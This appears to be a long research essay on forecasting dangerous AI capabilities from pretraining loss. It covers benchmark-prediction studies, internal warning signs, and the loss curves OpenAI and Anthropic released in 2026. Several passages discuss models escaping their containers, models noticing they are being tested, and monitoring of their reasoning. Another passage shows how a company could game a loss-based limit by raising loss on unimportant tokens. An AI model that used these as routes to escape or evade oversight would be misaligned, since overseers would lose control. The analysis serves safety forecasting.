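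Synthesis fits the pass-or-fail description better, because each project takes weeks and materials, so persistence helps less. Participants in the trial could try as often as they liked, but those who succeeded at assembling DNA or producing the virus typically needed only about two attempts, and most people ran out of time without succeeding. Pass or fail is a reasonable description of the outcome for any one person, but the number of people who could succeed with a model's help can still rise gradually. The harm from one success depends on the product. A toxic chemical's harm is mostly limited to the people it reaches, so the number of successes matters, whereas a single success with a pathogen that spreads from person to person could cause an irreversible disaster.

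An escape by a model fits the pass-or-fail description best, provided nobody can find and shut down the escaped copy. A developer may run many thousands of copies, but they are far from independent because they share the same parameters and often the same kind of container. If the container has a hole that the model can find and is inclined to use, many copies may get out, but otherwise even a million attempts may fail. Developers can watch for failed attempts and stop the copies, so these attempts are the most useful warning they are likely to get.

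The shared premise that harms are pass or fail is largely wrong for most cyberattacks, and early successful attacks will be evidence of what is coming. For an escape or a contagious pathogen, the premise is close enough to right that a forecaster has to rely on signs that come before any success.

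## Whether task success can be predicted from loss

Forecasting a harm before it first happens requires a measure that changes while every model still fails. Pretraining loss is one such measure, and developers can forecast it from compute. Wei left open whether anyone could then convert loss into a success rate, and doing so has proved much harder than forecasting the loss.

Nearly all the research on predicting task success from loss uses benchmarks, such as exam questions, that come with correct written answers. A forecaster worried about a break-in at a well-defended company has no successful model to learn from and usually no written solution, so a method that works well on exams may not help.

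### How wrong answers weaken the link

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which a multiple-choice score stops following compute. They tested five families of models, now several generations old, on twelve benchmarks. A multiple-choice score starts from the log-likelihood of the correct option and goes through these steps:

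1. Undo the logarithm to get the probability of the correct option, out of everything the model might write next.
2. Divide by the total probability of the listed options to get the correct option's share.
3. Turn the shares into accuracy or a Brier score. With more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them, so lower is still better.

The wrong options enter at step 2. Here is an invented question with four options:

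| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 2% | 10% |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 15%, 3%, 2% |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is five times as likely to write the correct answer, yet it fails a question that the smaller model passes. Real models can behave like this because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. The team found that, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude.

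For every question, they calculated how closely each score followed compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90 percent of questions. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability left this figure unchanged, because the correlation depends only on how the models rank. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the figure to about 40 percent. It was about as low for the Brier score and lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

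A longer test doesn't solve the problem, because these shifts don't cancel out. A forecaster who knows the average probability on wrong options still doesn't know whether one of them has a higher probability than the correct option on a particular question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but left open whether anyone could do this accurately.

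The result also qualifies the 2023 "mirage" paper, in which some jumps in performance disappeared when measured with Brier scores. A finer-grained score can make improvement look gradual without making it any easier to predict.

In a cyberattack, the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of options, which removes part of this problem. If the program samples the model's next command, the chance of getting a particular correct command is the probability the model assigns to it, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among wrong commands. If the program always picks the most probable command, it can still pick a wrong one that is more probable than the correct one, as in the table. In both cases, a forecaster can look up the probability of the correct command only if somebody already knows that command.

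### Jumps that finer scores do not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. When they plotted test results against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model with more training did about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss.

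On eight of their twelve datasets, results improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which results improved gradually. A forecaster who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no improvement on those four.

To check whether harsh scoring caused the flat line, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability of the correct option and by Brier score. The probability also began to improve only below the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they pointed out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better model. For example, a model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100 percent has an average Brier score of 1.5. Giving every option 25 percent instead improves the score to 0.75,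 although the model is no better at identifying the correct one.

This is good evidence that a continuous score can miss an ability until shortly before it appears, but it doesn't rule out an early sign. The comparison left out the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which Wei and colleagues had seen improving in 2022 while accuracy was still flat.

Knowing the threshold beforehand would be valuable to a forecaster. All four datasets had roughly the same one, so someone who had seen exam results start to rise at a loss of 2.2 might have guessed that maths results would too. But that number applies only to models with the same training text, tokenizer and design. The team suspected that the four datasets had a threshold because they were harder than the others. If so, a much harder task, such as breaking into a company, may have a threshold at a loss that no model has reached.

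Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

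The groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. As models grew, the share of copies that succeeded rose gradually, except for a sudden rise between two and three layers.

Suppose a training run has a 30 percent chance of producing the ability at the smallest of three model sizes, a 60 percent chance at the middle size and a 90 percent chance at the largest. If a company trains one model of each size, the chance that the ability first appears in the smallest is 30 percent, in the middle one 42 percent and in the largest 25 percent. The ability would seem to depend on reaching the size at which it first appeared, although the chance of producing it rose steadily across all three.

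The team also tested Qwen2.5, an existing language model with half a billion parameters. Training 80 such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they replaced some of its final parts with random numbers and retrained it 80 times. When a tenth of the retraining data came from the MMLU exam, some copies scored near zero and others reached at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The log-likelihoods also split into groups, but the copies' ordinary training loss clustered around a single value, so loss on general text did not show the split.

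The copies that scored near zero had failed to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. A version of Qwen2.5 with three times as many parameters learned the format in all 80 runs. But a company normally trains only one model at its largest size, so it can't estimate the chance that another run would have turned out differently. A failed test therefore doesn't show that models of that size can't do the task.

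### How often loss predicts a benchmark score

People who convert loss into test results often assume a curve of this form:

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such a curve fits. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that results can be predicted from loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, results got worse as loss improved, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend or jumped.

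The 39 percent figure mixes tasks that jump with tasks that show no trend, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. A flat result from small models may only mean that the task is too hard for them. Results also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in another study, which used a different number of answer choices. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, a trend appeared in Gadre's data but not in the other study, whose models covered a narrower range of losses.

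The choice of held-out text also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, models from the two groups with the same loss did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the held-out text reversed which group seemed better.

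Later work suggests that changes in training data cause much of the difficulty in predicting task success from loss. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the choice of pretraining data affects the relation between training loss and loss on test questions more than any other factor it examined. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with the same training data and equal loss have similar abilities, though it may not be possible to predict what those abilities will be.

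A company can trust a table of past losses and test results more if it trains the next model on the same data. But using better data is one of the main ways to improve a model, so the company has good reason to change the data. Each change makes the old table less reliable, even for tasks that earlier models could do.

Even predictions of loss from compute can be wrong when they extend far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues estimated the trend several times, each time from 128 training runs of small models. The estimates agreed closely near the data but diverged far beyond it. The small models also needed careful tuning. With only 4 combinations of training settings per size, the team could see no trend, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A forecaster who predicts loss from compute and then task success from loss can make errors in both steps.

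### Extrapolating accuracy itself

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoided one of those errors by leaving loss out. Working at Apple, they predicted accuracy directly from training compute, C:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

where A and α are positive constants fitted to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The curve has the same shape as the accuracy formula in the 2023 mirage paper, but a forecaster can fit it to measured accuracies without knowing how many tokens an answer has.

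Suppose accuracy is 10 percent at some level of compute and 25 percent with ten times as much. The negative logarithm has fallen from 2.30 to 1.39, or by about 40 percent, and the formula assumes that it will fall by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase:

| Relative compute | −log(accuracy) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 61% |

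The researchers ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the curve separately to twelve benchmarks. They then predicted results for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The worst error, on maths word problems, was 5.6 points.

They also tried predicting accuracy in two steps, first from compute to the likelihood of the correct answer, then from that likelihood to accuracy. In that comparison, the two-step method's average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve they used, against 1.5 for the direct method. The two-step method often fitted the existing models better, so a good fit to past results was a poor guide to which method would forecast well.

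These results count against the claim that benchmark scores are unpredictable. But the team fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They acknowledged that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task, and only if the training data stays the same. Models trained only on C4 web text scored no better than chance on code and maths.

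Those conditions help reconcile the Apple results with the 39 percent figure. Accuracy can be quite predictable once models have begun to succeed at a task, but it is much less predictable before then. A forecaster can't use the formula if every recorded attempt has failed, though sampling thousands of attempts may turn up a few successes and make it usable. Krajewski and colleagues also extended the formula to tests in which a model gets several attempts at a programming problem, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who can retry.

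The Apple team tested models only after pretraining, whereas companies release them after further training. To study what that further training can add, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the best 2 percent exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also fit newer ones well. On hard maths problems, the best scores at a given level of pretraining compute kept rising over time. If hacking scores behave more like maths scores than general-knowledge scores, a forecast from pretraining compute will be too low.

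### Scoring a solution that someone else wrote

A model that can't solve a problem may still have low loss on a correct solution. Evaluators can use that loss to measure progress before accuracy starts to rise.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) is mainly about reusing training text, but it also compares models' loss on test answers with their loss on general text. The models had between 14 million and 600 million parameters and scored close to chance on maths word problems, trivia and programming, so the team instead measured their loss on the reference answers, in bits per byte. Averaged over the tests, this loss followed the loss on general text along a single curve, whether the team had repeated the training text or paraphrased it.

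This shows that a smooth signal can exist where accuracy provides none. It doesn't show when accuracy will start to rise, because it never did for these models on these tests. The models also all trained on the same underlying collection of text, and loss predicts task success best under that condition.

Average loss on a solution can be a crude measure, because most of the words are easy to predict and only a few involve a hard decision. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to give more weight to the tokens that matter. They fed an expert solution to a model and recorded ten statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. They combined these with eight ways of weighting tokens, such as by the token's rarity or the model's uncertainty, to produce 80 measures.

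In their first test, they ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine the 80 measures, then used the result to rank the models on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with only 0.36 for loss on general web text. The models came from different developers and had different training, and ordinary loss predicts least well in such comparisons.

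A ranking shows which model is closer to success, but not how close, so the team's forecasting test was nearer to what a forecaster needs. They used copies of one 7-billion-parameter model from its first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, or about 18 times as much compute. Over ten benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points with the new measures, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. The new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, but they avoided most of the large errors of the other methods.

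Those ten benchmarks were easier multiple-choice tests, and Patel and colleagues used the model's early accuracy on each to learn how their measures relate to accuracy. If every early copy of the model had failed every question, they could still have tracked the measures as they rose, but they couldn't have known what value corresponded to success. They also didn't test the method on agents, which they list as a limitation.

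The likelihood a model assigns to the expert's solution also cannot substitute for the missing success rate, since the model can succeed with different wording or another method.

Both methods also need a solution for the model to read. In the ranking test, three strong AI models wrote the solutions, which was possible largely because AI could already do much of the work. Patel and colleagues suggest that human experts could write solutions for tasks that are still beyond AI. This seems feasible for a cyber range, since the people who build it can record a successful attack before any model can carry one out. A test based on that recording might miss progress by a model that is learning a different way in.

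Written solutions would be harder to get for the real harms. A break-in that depends on an undiscovered flaw has no written solution until somebody finds the flaw. Writing out a complete route to a dangerous pathogen would create a hazard. A developer who could describe how a model might escape would presumably fix the weakness, and the recorded solution would stop working. Evaluators can use safer substitutes, such as a harmless virus or a deliberately weakened container, but they must assume that progress on the substitute matches progress on the real task.

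### Warning signs inside a model

Changes inside a model can warn that an ability is about to appear, without requiring a written solution. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, if "moons" followed "Jupiter" earlier in the text, a model with this ability will expect "moons" the next time it reads "Jupiter". Earlier research had found that before induction appears, part of the model learns to look back at the previous token, so Howe used that change as a warning sign.

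Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, and the alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15 percent of the training up to that point. The alarms went off in almost exactly the same order as the models gained the ability. An alarm based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. A high correlation is therefore little evidence of a long lead time, because a measure that reacts only as the event happens can also match its timing perfectly.

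Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and applied it to two new set-ups. The predicted interval contained the event in all 10 runs of one and 9 of 10 runs of the other. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, then stretched the gap between alarm and event to about 2.3 times its usual length, so a fixed gap of 975 steps would have been badly wrong. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. This rule worked in all five runs of a further test.

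A useful alarm also must not go off when the ability isn't coming. Howe trained models that could never learn induction, either because induction was no use on their data or because they had too few layers. At first there were no false alarms. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for another purpose, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring an early change in the model's behavior as well as the internal sign removed these false alarms.

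If the same proportions held for a 90-day training run, and a dangerous ability appeared right at the end, the alarm would come about two weeks before it. That might be enough time to pause the run, though probably not to build new safeguards. But Howe doesn't claim the method works on frontier models. It covers one simple ability in small models, and companies don't have dozens of comparable runs to learn the timing from.

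The greatest obstacle is finding the internal sign. Researchers learned what comes before induction by studying models that had gained the ability, which they cannot do for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown. They could look for signs of simpler skills that the task seems to require, but they would have to guess which skills those are and how many a model needs.

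## Whether loss itself stays smooth and captures capability

Leading AI companies rarely publish their pretraining losses, so most research on what loss can predict uses small or old models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a curve covering several generations of their models. Forecasters who rely on loss tend to assume that it falls steadily and that a model with a lower loss can do more. The curves cast doubt on both assumptions.

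### What OpenAI measured

In an essay of November 22, Jakub Pachocki argues that most of the techniques AI companies use only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress an enormous body of text. Compression is mathematically equivalent to prediction. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a program can store that token in about −log₂(p) bits, so tokens with higher probability take less space. A model with a loss of 0.99 nats per token could store a text in about 1.43 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.76 in about 1.10.

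OpenAI scored its base models, right after pretraining, on held-out code from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists most of the values Pachocki gave. The German news article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) describes what he said came with GPT-3.5. The two middle columns below are calculated from the loss.

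| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, with fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which he doesn't name |

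The rows look close together because the loss is measured per token. Over a typical stretch of 20 tokens, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 adds up to 4.6 units of log-likelihood, so the better model gives the correct text about 100 times the probability that the other model does.

Only the last row is a forecast. Pachocki matched the other values with abilities after OpenAI had seen what the models could do. For the next range, he wrote that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He effectively concedes most of Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the chart.

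Pachocki still thinks loss could be the basis for a safety standard. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his proposal in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Companies would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects today's auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, and models to notice more often that they are being tested.

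Loss can be useful for setting a limit like this even if it can't support a forecast. Developers who can't predict the loss at which a harmful capability will appear can still slow down as loss falls. For this to work, loss has to be related to harmful capabilities, and developers need enough time to react.

Pachocki prefers a limit on loss partly because it would work however much of AI development companies automate. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, gave another reason to prefer it to a limit on computing power: companies are speeding up largely by getting more out of the same compute. Kaplan describes a similar experience at Anthropic, where better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A limit on operations would have missed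 much of that progress, while a limit on loss would reflect any part of it that improved pretraining.

### A slow decline, then a fast one

METR published its analysis of OpenAI's figures two days after the essay. Cotra and Denain plotted the losses by release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

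The change matters a great deal when estimating lead time from loss. Suppose a company's best model has a loss of 0.76, and a forecaster wants to know when its next model will reach Pachocki's range. The middle row uses the average pace implied by METR's two lines from November 2022 to November 2026.

| Assumed pace | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
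| Four-year average | 0.047 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

A forecaster who extended the old trend line at the start of 2026 would have been wrong by years, even though the measure was continuous and nobody had changed the test.

The earlier losses didn't fit a straight line well either. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released the two only months apart. Loss then stayed level from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for a dip with GPT-4.5, a larger model, and dropped again in early 2026. GPT-4.5's loss was about equal to that of GPT-5.5, which was released more than a year later, so some of the 2026 drop only brought ordinary releases back to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model.

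None of this contradicts the power laws, which relate loss to compute, data and model size for a given way of training. METR's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, and what happens between two dates depends on what a company decides to train. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a blog post, the textbook writer Raschka (2026) asked for the same chart with training compute on that axis. If the 2026 models lie on the curve extrapolated from earlier models, OpenAI lowered loss just by using more compute. If they lie well below it, OpenAI found better ways to train.

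The fast line can't continue indefinitely. At 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in under five years, but no model can predict every token of code that people could have written in several ways. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the loss is unavoidable. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss if the unavoidable part is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

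### Why loss fell faster in 2026

One explanation is that research sped up, with AI doing more of it. METR had reported on November 5 that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes the report and notes that Anthropic redacted much of the information METR relied on most. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Pachocki's essay is consistent with this explanation. He thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries.

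This explanation doesn't fit well with the size and timing of the change at OpenAI. A doubling of the pace is much smaller than a factor of seven, though the two figures measure different things at different companies. Improvements in pretraining also take time to reach a finished model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) guesses that this takes three to six months. If so, the break in February 2026 reflects research that people and AI systems finished between August and November 2025, when AI was contributing less than it did a year later.

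Another LessWrong user, gw, thinks old gains arrived late and all at once. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used computing power it had built up in the meantime for a quick series of larger runs. The timing is feasible, because gw puts Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra five to six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. gw called this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticized METR for leaving it out.

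A backlog fits the long plateau better than faster research does. A backlog also runs out, so loss should soon fall more slowly, whereas if AI is accelerating research, loss should keep falling at the same pace or faster. The internal model on OpenAI's chart already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the backlog, if that is what it was, hadn't run out by November.

The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted this in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, but noted OpenAI's admission that the held-out data is small. He also reported a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each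 harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4 has a total loss of 910 on a text of 1,000 tokens, or 0.91 per token. A later model that predicts the text equally well, but in 950 tokens, has a loss of 0.96 per token and so looks worse.

If OpenAI didn't correct for the change of tokenizer, the chart leaves out some progress between 2023 and 2025, and the true speedup in 2026 was less than sevenfold. But the change came well before the bend, so it can't have caused the fall that followed.

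The problem of which held-out text to use is harder to dismiss. If a company adds more or better code to its training data, loss on code falls faster than loss on other text, and Raschka lists the share of code among the things companies keep adjusting. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the held-out text can change which of two models looks better. A second loss curve, measured on ordinary prose, would show how much of the improvement was general.

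Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check, because it comes from another company with different test data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models. Kaplan warned that people can compare only its shape with OpenAI's, not its height. According to Techkoll, METR added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

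This makes it less likely that the bend is an artefact of OpenAI's test, and suggests that it looks so sharp because of OpenAI's unusual plateau. It seems most likely that OpenAI caught up after two poor years of pretraining, while pretraining also improved somewhat faster across the industry. If so, 0.156 a year is too high an estimate of future progress, and 0.022 is certainly too low.

### Capability scores that did not bend

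If loss measures intelligence, a sevenfold speedup should show up in what models can do. METR looked for it in its own index and in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI builds by combining results from many benchmarks into one scale. Neither index shows a break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note, which METR says is less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They think models also differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. A model that can write at length before it answers can plan, try an approach, notice an error and start again. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this ability, but both indices let models write as much as they need. The researchers suggest that how much each of the two factors contributes has varied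 across OpenAI's models over time.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30 percent of the time on its first try. If it learns to make five independent tries and can recognize a correct answer, its success rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, though its knowledge and pretraining loss haven't changed. A later model with better pretraining might get the question right 50 percent of the time on its first try. With five tries, it would succeed 97 percent of the time. That is 14 percentage points better than the earlier model with five tries, whereas the earlier model gained 53 points by going from one try to five.

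The indices could have stayed on a straight line because OpenAI's models improved from 2024 by learning to use long outputs, while their pretraining did not improve, and then improved mainly through pretraining in 2026. This explanation is a little too convenient, though, because it has two factors, one of which isn't measured separately, so it could fit almost any pair of curves.

If pretraining drove progress in 2026, scores should have improved faster than before on tasks that models must answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning far exceeded the forecast, which suggests that they did. This is one rough estimate and can't settle whether pretraining drove the progress, but it is what we would expect from the METR note.

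Capability indices may also hide a real acceleration. dprkay suggests that their scores could be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and companies train models in response to benchmarks.

But growth in these indices has sped up before. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and METR's time horizon began growing about 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train to write out long chains of thought, and with more use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was close to flat at the time. A forecaster who relied on loss would therefore have missed the 2024 acceleration in capability, and would have reported an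 acceleration in 2026 that does not appear in the indices.

nostalgebraist (2024) observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began that year, that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic a year after OpenAI. That would undercut METR's explanation for Anthropic's progress, which relies mostly on AI doing research. It would also mean that a change in a stage of training that loss doesn't measure can double the rate at which a company's models improve.

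### How success can rise while loss stands still

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, published on December 4, makes this point with OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

Kaplan compares two pairs of models. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Lorica attributes much of the widest gap, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four models but the third-highest score.

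The table also includes some evidence in favor of loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to track ability reasonably well when models are trained similarly after pretraining. It fails when that later training differs, as it now does in most of the comparisons a forecaster wants to make.

Part of the reason is that OpenAI measures loss before the later stages begin, so they can't change it. Written reasoning can't improve the loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges, because the model has no chance to make notes before it predicts each token.

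Pretraining and reinforcement learning also reward different things. In pretraining, a model learns to continue a text as its author would have, even if that author makes mistakes and never checks their work. The model may be able to check a calculation but rarely do so, because most texts don't include such checks. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the right final answer, so it learns to check more often. Raschka summarizes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software that connects it to tools and files, lets it apply that knowledge.

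The effect can be very large on a long task. A model that completes each step of the earlier 20-step attack 80 percent of the time completes the whole attack about 1 percent of the time. Suppose further training teaches it to notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same 80 percent chance of success. It then completes each step 96 percent of the time and the whole attack 44 percent of the time. This works only if a failed step doesn't alert the defenders or end the attempt, but the base model doesn't need to get any better at predicting text.

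Better elicitation can have the same effect after training has finished. In their 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind cautioned that tests can understate a model's abilities if evaluators don't draw them out well. Someone may later find a better prompt, connect the model to a debugger or let it work for ten times as long. These changes don't appear on training curves, and if the parameters are public, people can make them without the developer's involvement. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a model's unchanged loss whether its users have found ways to do more with it.

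### Loss as a limit on development

Like Pachocki, Kaplan wants companies to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he offered to work with OpenAI on common measures. But he said that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game a limit based on it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last of these follows from the table above. A company barred from lowering its loss further can still go from 127 to 149 by training the same base model differently. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, so the limit might steer companies towards the kind of training they find harder to make safe. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that companies could do as much later training as they liked. Pachocki did write that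 limits should rest on "perplexity and other measurements", which could include a test of the finished model, but he didn't name the other measurements.

A company that wanted to cheat could easily game a limit on loss. If the limit required a loss of at least 0.70 and its model had a loss of 0.67, the company could raise the loss by 0.4 on the tenth of tokens that matter least, such as spacing and comments. The average loss would rise to 0.71, so the model would comply while being hardly less able to write software. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought loss was harder to game than most other plausible measures.

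Companies could also end up on different sides of a loss limit without cheating. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so its loss per token is lower for the same quality of prediction. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 240 on a passage of 1,000 characters. One company splits the passage into 300 tokens and reports 0.80, and the other splits it into 400 and reports 0.60. Only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70, though both have a loss of 0.24 per character. OpenAI staff, including Boaz Barak, answered that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment wasn't hard. That seems right for tokenizers, but agreeing on a shared test text that no company has trained on would take more work.

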